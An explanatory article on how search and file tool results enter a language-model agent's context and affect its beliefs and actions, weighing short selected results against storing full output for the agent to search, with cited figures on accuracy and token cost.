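# How search and file results shape what language-model agents believe and do

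## How a tool result enters an agent's reasoning

A language-model agent consists of a large language model and a program that calls it in a loop. The model reads text and writes more text, which can include requests to use tools, such as searching files, opening a web page or running a command. The program carries out each request, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, until the model answers without requesting another tool. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do research assistants that search the web. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "simply models using tools in loops".

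The harness is the program around the model, and a tool result is the text that a tool returns. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Its context is all the tokens it can see at a given step, and the context window is the hard limit on the context's size. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the context normally opens with a system prompt, a fixed block of instructions from the developer, and also holds a description of each available tool. The user's request comes next, followed by everything that has happened since.

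### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer enters a discount code. The model has not seen the shop's code. It writes a short structured request: run a keyword search for `apply_discount`. At this point nothing has happened yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness reads the request, runs the search and gets back four file names:

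```
archive/checkout_2023.py
scripts/replay_orders.py
shop/checkout.py
tests/test_checkout.py
```

The harness now calls the model a second time, sending the original messages again, followed by the model's request and the four lines. It has to resend everything because the model has no memory of earlier calls beyond what is in the text.

The model has only the file names to choose by. Suppose it opens the first file, an abandoned version of the checkout code that subtracts the discount after adding tax. The file has no comment marking it as unused. The model writes that the discount comes off after tax, searches for where the shop adds tax, and a few calls later reports a cause unrelated to the live site. The same model with the same request might have found the bug at once if it had opened `shop/checkout.py`.

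The practice of interleaving written reasoning with tool calls goes back to *ReAct* (2022), in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted a Google model to alternate between a "thought", an action and an observation while it answered questions using Wikipedia. They sorted a sample of its failures by hand and found that 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

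### What the next output depends on

A formula makes the mechanism exact. Let $x$ stand for the instructions: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ be the model's successive outputs, each with its reasoning and its tool call, and let $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ be the results. Then the model draws its output at step $t$ from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, a_1, r_1, a_2, r_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

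The bar means "given". Yao and colleagues wrote the agent's policy in nearly this form. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe a single step, in which the system runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. The function $P$ stays fixed while the agent works because training is over, so two runs of the same agent on the same request can differ only through random sampling and the tool results. Researchers can therefore run a simple experiment by holding $x$ constant, changing one $r$, and observing the later $a$'s.

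In the shop example, $r_1$ is the list of four files and $r_2$ is the contents of the abandoned one. Both remain to the right of the bar at every later step, so a mistaken result can cause errors long after the call that produced it. The model may read the result again directly, or it may read the sentence about the discount and the tax that it wrote based on $r_2$. That sentence is now part of $a_3$ and will stay in the context even if the harness deletes $r_2$.

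Many harnesses shorten old results, drop them, or replace a stretch of history with a summary, because a long session would otherwise overflow the context window. The programming site indepth.dev compared several such policies on one small bug fix, keeping the model and the opening prompt the same. The agent failed in all three trials when the harness cut every result to its first 500 characters, but succeeded in all three when the harness left the three newest results whole and cut only the older ones. Three trials on one bug are too few to rank the policies, but they show how directly the agent's behaviour depends on what remains visible in its context.

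*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect on a larger set of tasks, 116 questions about long past conversations. With keyword search, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% correctly in a harness the researchers built and 76.7% in Claude Code. Not all of that gap comes from how each harness displays results. The custom harness also gave the model advice suited to the type of question, and it put fifteen passages from a different kind of search into the context before the model asked for anything. But those passages are also text that the model's output is conditioned on, chosen by the harness rather than the model.

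The formula also has no term that marks whether text is true. A model's context is a single sequence of tokens, with no equivalent of a database's "verified" column. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) traces this to the first step of processing, where the model uses the same function to turn every token into a vector, whether the token came from the developer or from a stranger. After that step, no tag separates the trusted vectors from the others. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes generation as a repeated cycle in which the model makes one pass through the network, draws one token and appends it, with no verification in between.

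Anthropic's interface, like others, wraps each tool result in a labelled block, so the model can learn to treat that text differently from a user's instructions. The label shows only where the text came from, so it doesn't tell the model whether the text is accurate. The model can still doubt a result that conflicts with something else in the context or with what it learned in training, but that doubt has to arise through the same next-token prediction that produces the rest of its output.

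According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, earlier versions of Claude Code returned "No files found" for a badly formed search pattern, even when the text existed in the files. A failed search therefore put the same words in the context as a search that had found nothing, and the model had no other way to tell them apart. An overloaded server's error message could also reach the model as if it were the content of a web page. Anthropic has since fixed both faults.

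### Belief as what an agent states and does

The agent in the example could be said to have come to believe something false about the tax. Whether a language model has beliefs in the way a person does is an open question in philosophy, but experiments on tool results don't need to settle it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures two observable behaviors: the answer a model gives when asked about a claim, and the tool call it picks when a task forces a choice that depends on the claim. In this working sense, a belief is a claim that the agent states or acts on, and it has changed if the distribution of answers or actions differs once the new text is in the context. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a belief as whatever guides the model's response,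 even if the model does not hold it to be true in any deeper sense.

Describing strong models as having beliefs helps predict their answers and decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief, then used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so a single answer from a weak model is a poorer guide to what it will do next.

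A model's statements and actions can still change at different rates. Geng and colleagues gave models survey questions and small tasks before and after the models either read long political texts or researched the same topics with a search agent. After doing research, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 1.7% of the questions and its choice of action on 9.9%, so asking only for its opinion would have missed most of the change. After reading, Grok 4 changed its statements slightly more often than its actions (27.2% versus 23.3%). The questions concerned matters of opinion, such as gun control, so these changes can't be counted as errors.

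In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a starker split between what a model reports and what it does. They had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a maze drawn in text. In three cases chosen as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. Across 3,194 moves, they also estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move for the position that the model's internal state appeared to encode. The loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first, so reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Correctly repeating a fact from a tool result therefore doesn't show that an agent will act on it in its next command, and experiments that record only final answers don't test whether it does.

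### What the common tools return

Tools return quite different kinds of results because their developers chose different defaults. According to Anthropic, the five tools that agents in Claude Code use most to find and read things behave as follows.

| Tool | What it does | What the model gets by default |
|---|---|---|
| Grep | Searches inside files for a pattern of characters | The names of the files that match, without the matching lines |
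| Glob | Searches for files by name | Up to 100 file names, in order of modification time |
| Read | Opens a file | The text from the first line on, with line numbers; for a very long file, the first part and a notice |
| WebSearch | Searches the web | Titles and addresses, without the pages |
| WebFetch | Opens a web page | Usually a smaller model's answer to a question about the page |

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of absence than it looks. With the tool in the last row, the agent sends an address and a question, a smaller model reads the page, and the agent sees only that model's reply. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design". The smaller model may report that the page does not mention something only because the question did not ask about it. Grep can also miss text that exists, because it skips files that the project's version-control system is set to ignore, while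 Glob lists them.

Keyword search of this kind finds exact strings, so a search for "discount" will miss code that only uses the word "voucher". Semantic search tries to solve this by comparing meanings. A separate model turns each passage, and the query, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tool returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, best match first. Some keyword tools also rank their results. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage higher when it contains the query's words often and when those words are rare elsewhere. Designers can also combine the two kinds of search, or add a reranker, a model that scores each result against the query and re-sorts the list before the agent sees it.

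Plain file search does none of this and lists matches in the order in which it walks through the folders, which is why the archive came first in the shop example. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, tested how well that order reflects relevance. They ran a scripted search, of the kind coding agents use, on 500 real bug reports from Python projects where they knew which file the eventual repair had changed. The right file came first in 24.2% of the tasks, and in 22.6% when they shuffled the same lists at random. Directory order therefore carries almost no information about relevance, though anyone used to web search engines would expect the top line to be the best. The search stopped at 50 files, and in 221 of the 500 tasks it did not return the right file.

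Search results may not even follow directory order. Claude Code's Grep is built on ripgrep, a popular search program. According to ripgrep's *FAQ*, it searches many files in parallel, so its results appear in a somewhat arbitrary order that can change between runs unless the user asks it to sort them. The code editor Zed gives its agent file names in alphabetical order. A list of names alone doesn't show how it was ordered.

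Record lookups fetch entries from a company's own systems, such as bug reports, code reviews and meeting transcripts. They return whole records with many fields, most of them irrelevant to the question, and one call can return 200 records or more. In the logs of a public tool that connects agents to such services, Petrova and colleagues found that 37% of the calls for one type of project record returned more than 8,000 tokens.

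All of this reaches the model in the same way, as text in its context. If the agent in the example opens `shop/checkout.py`, it will find the bug, but it may also find, a few lines up, a payment service password that a developer once pasted there. The password then stays in the context, and the model can copy it into any later message or command. Because the model cannot decide what a result should contain before the text arrives, whoever builds the tools has to decide. They must choose whether a tool should return a short selection, return everything at once, or save the full output in a file for the agent to search. They must also decide what a result should never contain.

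## The case for short, selected results

Many agent developers think tools should return short, carefully selected results. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a post from September 2025, illustrates why with an address book. An ordinary program can find a contact by checking every entry, because computer memory is plentiful. An agent with a `list_contacts` tool has to read the whole book into its context, where nearly all the entries are useless to it. Anthropic recommends building a `search_contacts` tool instead. For the same reason, it prefers a tool that searches logs and returns the matching lines with some surrounding text to one that returns entire logs.

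The post also advises leaving out technical identifiers, which are less likely to affect what the agent does next than a plain name or file type. In its example, a Slack thread takes 206 tokens with the identifiers and 72 without. But the agent needs an identifier to fetch the replies to a message, so Anthropic suggests letting it request either a "concise" or a "detailed" version.

A second post from the same month, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, turns this into a general rule, which is to find "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome likely. It argues that a model has an "attention budget" and that every added token uses some of it. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case to researchers who build search engines, who have traditionally tried to miss as few relevant documents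 as possible. Dai and colleagues want search to act as a "noise gate" when a model reads the results, because they think it is risky to leave the filtering to the model alone.

### SWE-agent's search tools

The approach goes back at least to *SWE-agent* (2024), in which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues described an early agent for repairing real software bugs. They argued that models need tools designed for them, just as human programmers benefit from a good code editor. SWE-agent's search commands returned at most 50 results. If a search found more, the agent saw only a suggestion to write a more specific query. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and the harness collapsed all but the five newest tool results to one line each.

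To find out which of these choices mattered, they changed one at a time and ran the agent on 300 bug reports, using GPT-4 Turbo as its model.

| Change to the design | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Old results stay in the context in full | 15.0% |

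The one-by-one search did worse than no special search. Agents tended to call "next" until they had seen every match, which could exhaust their budget or their context window. Each result was very short, so the length of a single result is a poor measure of how much of either a tool will use. Some of the gaps in the table are also small. The difference between SWE-agent's own search and no special search is seven bugs out of 300, which could be chance.

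Models have improved a great deal since SWE-agent was tested with GPT-4 Turbo. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 100 tasks in several harnesses. A bare harness, with a command line as its only working tool and no system prompt, was about as accurate as Claude Code or Codex. The study compared whole harnesses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of result length. But it suggests that a strong model can now manage without the special tools that helped GPT-4 Turbo, so SWE-agent's percentages are best treated as a record of how older models performed.

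### The argument from attention

The claim that extra text makes a model less accurate rests partly on how models read. Inside the model are many components called attention heads. At each step, a head gives every token in the context a score for how well it matches what the step needs. It then turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the information that the tokens carry. The function that turns scores into weights is the softmax. With scores $s_1, \ldots, s_N$, the weight on token $i$ is

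$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \cdots + e^{s_N}}$$

The weights always sum to one, so whatever weight an added token receives comes out of the share of the others.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each match in a search result counts as one item, and that the match the agent needs scores 6 and the others score 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, the right match gets 403/(403 + 49), or 89% of the weight, in a list of 50. In a list of 1,200 it gets 403/(403 + 1,199), or 25%. If four of the wrong matches in the list of 50 resemble the right one closely enough to score 5.5, the right match's share falls to 28%, almost as large a drop as adding 1,150 irrelevant matches would cause.

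Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, calculate that to keep half the attention weight among $N$ tokens, a token must score about $\ln N$ above the typical score of the rest. That margin is 3.9 for 50 tokens and 7.1 for 1,200. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove more generally that if scores stay between fixed limits, the weight on every token shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows, however well the model has learned its task.

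The theorem describes what happens with enough items, and how many is enough depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores, so it does not prove that accuracy must fall at the lengths that agents deal with. Veličković and colleagues measured that gap in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was 5.7, and with that gap no token out of 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the weight. The largest gap was 14.8, and a head with that gap could still put over 70% of its weight on one token among a million. Models also don't have to use softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses an alternative that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that adding more of them takes no weight from the relevant ones.

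A lower attention weight also does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small open models. Each had to recall a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a longer text, while Liu measured how much attention the heads most involved in the task paid to that sentence. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy barely fell until the sentence's share of attention dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell steeply. That model stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but its accuracy was between 11% and 21% when the filler was 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of similar sentences about secret codes.

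Most of that damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Sentences that only shared the same form did little harm in contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, where Liu could separate the two kinds. Across all five models, the attention left on the right sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in errors, while text length explained 2 to 8%. Liu tested models of at most 3 billion parameters on one artificial task, and larger models may cope better with contradictions.

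The attention argument is therefore a better reason to select results carefully than to keep them short. In the online shop example, the search returned only four file names, so a cap of 50 matches would not have excluded the abandoned checkout file. That file misled the agent because it closely resembled the live one.

### Ways to shorten a result

The simplest way to shorten results is to cap them, and the choice of unit matters. *Tool Output Design*, a lesson by the web-hosting company Vercel on building a coding agent, caps searches at 50 matches, files at 500 lines and command output at 5,000 characters. A cap on matches or lines keeps each one whole but doesn't limit the total length, because a single line of machine-generated code can be enormous. A cap on characters or bytes limits the total but can cut a record in half. Tokens correspond most directly to cost and to space in the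 context, but models divide the same text into tokens differently.

Default caps vary widely. The figure for Claude Code comes from Anthropic, and the one for SWE-agent comes from Kumar's *TurnCost* (2026). *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) prints the template its agent uses to display command output. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined the code of seven agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build their own harnesses, and found that three do not cut tool output at all. The last two rows of the table come from that survey.

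| Software | Default cap on one tool result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25,000 tokens |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters, roughly 25,000 tokens |
| Live-SWE-agent | 10,000 characters: the first 5,000 and the last 5,000 |
| smolagents | 20,000 characters: longer results lose their middle |
| langchain-core | 500 characters: the first 500 |

There is little evidence about which result size is best. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared caps of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 tasks but reported that the test was inconclusive. Its logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether any result had reached the cap.

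Most results may be too small for these caps to matter. In 600 published runs of coding agents, Kumar found that the median tool result was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. He also found that the harness had cut fewer than 1% of results. He attributes this to tools in the style of SWE-agent, which return a few hundred tokens by design. The collection left out runs that hit their turn limit, so very long results may be more common in practice.

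When a result exceeds the cap, the harness has to drop part of it. Vercel keeps the end of a command's output because failed tests and builds usually print their errors last. For a ranked list, it makes sense to keep the beginning, where the best matches are. Live-SWE-agent keeps both ends, which is safer when the kind of output is unknown but loses any error message in the middle.

The harness can add a notice about whatever it removes. Vercel considers a silent cut "worse than no truncation at all", because the model will act as if it had seen everything. Its search tool therefore reports the total number of matches along with the first 50. Live-SWE-agent's notice gives the number of missing characters and suggests using a more selective search pattern or viewing fewer lines. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that suggests handing a long output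 to a helper agent, but makes this suggestion only to agents that can start one.

When search results are cut short, including advice in the notice seems to help. In the runs that Kumar studied, agents narrowed the query in their next action 76.9% of the time after a notice with advice and 44.0% of the time after a notice without it. However, there were only 50 notices without advice, and the two kinds were not randomly assigned.

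A cap on an unranked list drops matches almost arbitrarily, because the order of files in a folder has little to do with their relevance. Some developers therefore rank the matches before cutting the list. Entire's *How We Improved Agentic Search* describes a software company's code search tool that puts definitions of a term at the top and source files ahead of tests. In the shop example, this ranking would move the test file down, but it might still leave the archive at the top, because the abandoned file presumably defines `apply_discount` too.

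A summary can shorten a result much further than a cap. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* typically reduces a result to 50 to 200 characters, so a search becomes a line such as "23 matches found". Anthropic describes a version in which a second agent searches. That agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens in its own context, but the main agent receives only its report, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent then depends on the second agent's judgement of what was important.

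Harnesses can also shorten results after the agent has used them. Anthropic counts clearing old tool results among the safest ways to save context space, because an agent rarely needs the raw result of a call it made long ago. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a bug-fixing run in which the harness cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's context and kept the full text on disk. The model may lose a detail that turns out to matter later, a risk Anthropic acknowledges for summaries of old context.

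### What a long result costs

The saving in money is easier to establish than the gain in accuracy. Because the harness sends the whole context to the model again at every turn, the developer pays for a tool result many times over. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the processed form of text that the model has already read and charging much less to reuse it. If a result has $r$ tokens and stays in the context for $k$ further turns, it costs

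$$r\,(p_{\text{write}} + k\,p_{\text{read}})$$

where $p_{\text{write}}$ is the price per token of reading new text and storing it, and $p_{\text{read}}$ is the price of reusing it. Park and colleagues paid $5.50 and $0.22 per million tokens for these with Claude Opus 5.5.

If a search finds 1,200 matches of 25 tokens each and the tool returns them all, the result is 30,000 tokens long, and the model rereads 600,000 tokens over 20 further turns. With caching, the first reading costs about 16.5 cents and the rereading 13.2 cents, or about 30 cents in total. Returning only fifty matches takes 1,250 tokens and costs 1.2 cents over the same 20 turns. Without caching, at $4.40 per million tokens, the long result would cost $2.77 and the short one 12 cents. The long result costs 24 times as much as the short one either way, but caching reduces the saving by a factor of nine. Estimates that ignore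 caching therefore exaggerate the benefit of short results, and Kumar calculates that they overstate the cost of a whole run about sevenfold when caching works almost perfectly.

Park and colleagues found that rereading still made up as much as 73% of the total expense of long sessions. They also counted a line of tool output as used if the agent later mentioned a value from it, such as a file path or a number. By that count, agents used 27% of the tokens that tools returned and nothing from 36% of the results. This misses some real uses, such as when an agent reads a file and learns that the bug is elsewhere. Even so, the figures suggest that a tool able to predict what the agent needs could leave out much of what tools now return.

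### When a short result costs more

The hard part of shortening results is predicting what the agent will need. *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes GitHub's test of RTK, a utility that shortens command output before an agent reads it. Individual results got shorter, but when the missing text mattered, the agent sometimes reopened the original output or ran the command again. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, while the task completion rate held steady. GitHub limits this finding to its own harness and workloads.

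*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* describes a similar effect in an agent that analysed records of a computer's activity. A bug in how the harness shortened results broke 40% of the agent's calls, and the number of calls rose from 53 to 68.

At the prices above, large cuts to results usually save money, but small ones can lose it. In a session that already holds 100,000 tokens, each extra turn costs 2.2 cents in rereading alone. Cutting 1,200 matches to 50 saves 28 cents, which is worthwhile even if the agent needs ten more calls to find something the cut removed. Halving a typical 200-token result saves only a tenth of a cent over 20 turns, so the developer loses money if one such cut in 20 makes the agent ask again. Vercel accepts that its 500-line cap turns one reading of a 2,000-line file into four, but argues that four short readings are cheaper. That is true if the agent stops early,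 but if it needs the whole file, it reads the same text and the developer pays for three more turns.

Kumar found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost between runs, and the average size of results for 4%. Turns and cost are partly related by definition, because the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its turns. Still, a method that shortens results but adds turns is likely to cost more than it saves.

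GitHub's first attempts at a compressor cut too much, which raised costs and lowered the share of tasks that agents completed. The version it released treats output according to its type. It leaves source code, the differences between two versions of a file, and the output of arbitrary scripts unchanged. It makes search results more compact but keeps every match, unlike a 50-match cap. The compressor removes content only from repetitive output, such as the progress messages of an installation or a test run, and only when the saving is substantial. In an experiment with Copilot's users, this version reduced costs by 5.5%, and GitHub detected no material loss of quality.

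GitHub also saved about 3%, without removing any information from files, by dropping the line numbers that Copilot's file viewer had been adding. Copilot's current editing tools no longer used them.

When the compressor removes something, the harness saves the complete original and gives the agent a direct way to retrieve it. In GitHub's offline tests, agents hardly ever did so. GitHub considers this a good sign, because frequent retrieval would suggest that the compressor had removed something valuable. An agent that doesn't notice a gap won't retrieve the original either, but that should have lowered the success rate, and GitHub found no statistically significant drop.

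## The case for storing full output and letting the agent search it

GitHub keeps the original output as a backup, but some developers make the stored copy the main way of delivering long output. They doubt that anyone can predict which part an agent will need. A tool's designer decides what to cut before the task exists, whereas the agent knows the task and learns more about it as it works. A line that looked irrelevant at step 5 may explain an error at step 30. The agent can search for that line if the harness saved it to a file. Otherwise, the agent has to run the command again, which may be slow and may give different output.

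Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, stores long output in full and lets the agent search it. Katz, in *Dynamic context discovery*, objects that cutting long output "can lead to data loss". As models have improved, Cursor has had more success giving them fewer details at the start and letting them fetch the rest. It still keeps the output of its own tools short, and stores long output from shell commands and outside services, which nobody designed for its agent. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about output whose form the harness's developers don't control.

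### How file delivery works

The harness can put a tool's output directly in the model's context (inline delivery) or save it to a file and give the model a pointer (file delivery). Suppose the agent investigating the online shop runs `scripts/replay_orders.py`, which recalculates a day's orders and prints a line for each. The output has 20,000 lines, or about 300,000 tokens, and the orders with wrong totals are somewhere in the middle.

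The harness first checks whether the output is longer than a set limit. *Context Management for Deep Agents* (Curme and Daugherty, 2026) describes an open-source harness from the software company LangChain with a limit of 20,000 tokens. If an output is longer than that, the harness saves all of it to a file and gives the model only the file's path and the first 10 lines. In the shop example, these lines show what an entry looks like but not where the faulty orders are.

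To see more, the model then has to query the file. It might search for the discount code, get back 12 matching lines with their line numbers, and read the 40 lines around the first suspicious total. The preview, the search results and the lines it reads add 62 lines to the context, or a little under 1,000 tokens. A cap that kept only the beginning and end of the output would have removed every faulty order.

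In the formula from the first section, the result $r_t$ is now only a pointer to a file, and the model's later calls determine which parts of the file appear in later results. Sen and colleagues call this progressive disclosure. It requires at least one extra tool call, and the model has to recognize that the rest of the result is in the file.

The best preview depends on the output. Cursor's agent starts with the end of the file, and Vercel also keeps the end of a command's output. If the output has predictable sections, the harness can provide a table of contents. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* for a chemistry simulator whose reports run to 847,000 characters. For one short report, the agent received 19 section titles with their starting line numbers, such as "Solution composition" at line 112, and could then choose which lines to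 read. Such an index is more informative than ten opening lines, but it requires a program that can recognise the sections.

Cursor and LangChain also store the conversation. When the context fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary and saves the full version to a file, where the agent can look up details the summary left out. Cursor also stores in files the descriptions of tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. In runs that used such a tool, this reduced total token use by 46.9%. That experiment didn't measure the effect of storing tool results, for which Katz reports that the harness needed fewer summaries but gives no number.

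Joshi (2026) warns in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that saved output can also be a security risk, because it may contain unmasked secrets.

### Filtering output with code

An agent that can write programs can use one to read the stored output for it. In *Code execution with MCP*, a post from November 2025, Anthropic proposes letting the model write a program that calls the tools and processes their results. The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. The results go into the program's variables, and only what the program prints enters the context. In one example, the model sees five rows of a spreadsheet instead of 10,000.

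This also saves the model from copying text from one tool to another. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript, then writes it all out again in the next call. Anthropic estimates that this could take an additional 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. A program can instead pass the transcript directly between the tools.

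Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives a fuller example, in which a manager asks which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budgets. Ordinary tool calls would put more than 2,000 expense items in the context and leave the model to add them up. A program can total each person's expenses, compare each total with the limit and print the names of the two or three who went over.

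In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Anthropic doesn't report the number of questions, so it is hard to tell whether these gains are more than chance. The earlier post reports a larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but that reduction comes from loading tool descriptions only when the agent needs them.

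A program handles only the cases its author expected. If one employee's expenses were in a different currency, the budget program would add them up anyway and print a plausible list of names. A model reading the items might have noticed the problem. A model writing a filter has to predict what will matter, as a tool designer does, but it knows the task and can print a few rows first. Anthropic recommends documenting the format of each tool's output so that the model can write correct code. It considers the method less useful when the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results. Developers also have to maintain a secure sandbox with resource limits and monitoring.

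### Finding answers in large collections of text

*Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that agents can find what they need in stored text. Cao, Yin and colleagues gave Codex, running GPT-5, a question and the path to a file or folder, and let it search, read and write programs freely. They drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks.

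BrowseComp-Plus questions require combining facts from a collection of 100,000 web documents. The two Oolong benchmarks require counting and comparing items across a whole long document. LongBench-v2 has multiple-choice questions about many kinds of long text, and Natural Questions has questions whose answers are short facts from Wikipedia. For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-5 either text directly in its context or a search tool it could call repeatedly.

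| Benchmark | Text to search | Text in context | Search tool | Codex with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 750 million tokens | 20.0 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| Oolong-Synthetic | 536,000 tokens | 59.2 | 31.4 | 71.8 |
| Oolong-Real | 385,000 tokens | 22.5 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| LongBench-v2 | 188,000 tokens | 61.0 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 27.0 | 49.0 | 56.0 |

The scores for text in context mean little on the first and last benchmarks. Those collections were far too large for the context window, so GPT-5 saw a random sample of about 100,000 tokens and probably answered largely from what it had learned in training. On the other three benchmarks, it could read up to 200,000 tokens at once and went through longer texts in overlapping parts. Files helped on both Oolong benchmarks but made almost no difference to accuracy on LongBench-v2, where the average text was short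 enough to read all at once.

Files still cut the average cost per question from 43 cents to 13 on LongBench-v2 and from $1.42 to 19 cents on Oolong-Synthetic. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the file-based agent cost 70 cents per question, while the agent with a search tool cost 24 cents.

One Oolong-Real question shows why searching can work better than either reading or fixed tools. The agent had to find the last spell a certain character cast in each episode of a long transcript. It wrote a program that split the transcript by episode and looked for spell names. The program missed many cases, so the agent inspected the intermediate output, found other ways the transcript referred to spells, and extended the search. A tool designer could hardly have anticipated those expressions.

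Cao and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 17.3% over the best published results, using the better of two coding agents on each benchmark. Most of that improvement comes from Oolong-Real, where Claude Code raised the best score from 24.1 to 37.5. Without that benchmark, the average improvement is about 8%. Several of the published scores come from full benchmarks rather than the 200-question samples.

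Adding a search tool to Codex didn't reliably help. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 88.5% to 84.0% with semantic search and to 78.5% with BM25, a keyword ranking method. Agents with these tools also ran fewer searches of their own, about 8 to 10 per question instead of 15. Cao and colleagues suspect that the ranked lists replaced more thorough exploration, but they leave the cause open. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, the score was 90% with semantic search and 89% without a search tool, so only the loss with BM25 appeared in both comparisons.

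The layout of the stored text may also matter. Without a search tool, Codex answered 89 of those 100 questions when each document was a separate file and 83 when one large file held them all. With separate files, it ran fewer searches and read specific ranges of lines more often. The six-question difference could be chance, and the two layouts tied when Codex had BM25. Still, a harness can easily save each tool result in its own file.

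### What file delivery asks of the agent

Storing full output helps only if the agent opens the right file and recognises what it needs, which can't be taken for granted. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three GPT models left the simulator's report unopened in 42 to 60% of runs. Sen and colleagues found that the score for Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when keyword search results went to a file.

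Models also differ in how well they find things in files. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had 11 models write database queries to answer 100 questions about a retail business. The models needed the database's schema, a description of its tables and columns about 6,000 tokens long. McMillan either put the whole schema in the prompt or left it in files for the agent to search and read.

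Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google averaged 79.8% with files and 77.1% with the schema in the prompt. These averages leave out Claude Opus 4.5, which McMillan tested only with files. For five open models, files lowered the average from 72.3% to 64.6%. Most of that loss came from Qwen3-32B, which dropped from 70.9% to 48.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick, which dropped from 74.8% to 60.9%. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout each scored about the same either way. McMillan suggests that the open models had different amounts of training in using tools, but didn't test this.

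The experiment shows what a model gains or loses by having to search for information that could have been in its prompt, and the loss was large for the weaker models. These models are from 2025, and newer open models may search better. Because 6,000 tokens fit easily into a prompt, the experiment can't show how the two methods compare on output that is too long to include. In a separate test, Claude models could still find the right tables among 10,000 when McMillan divided the schema into files by subject, but they didn't have to write queries at that size.

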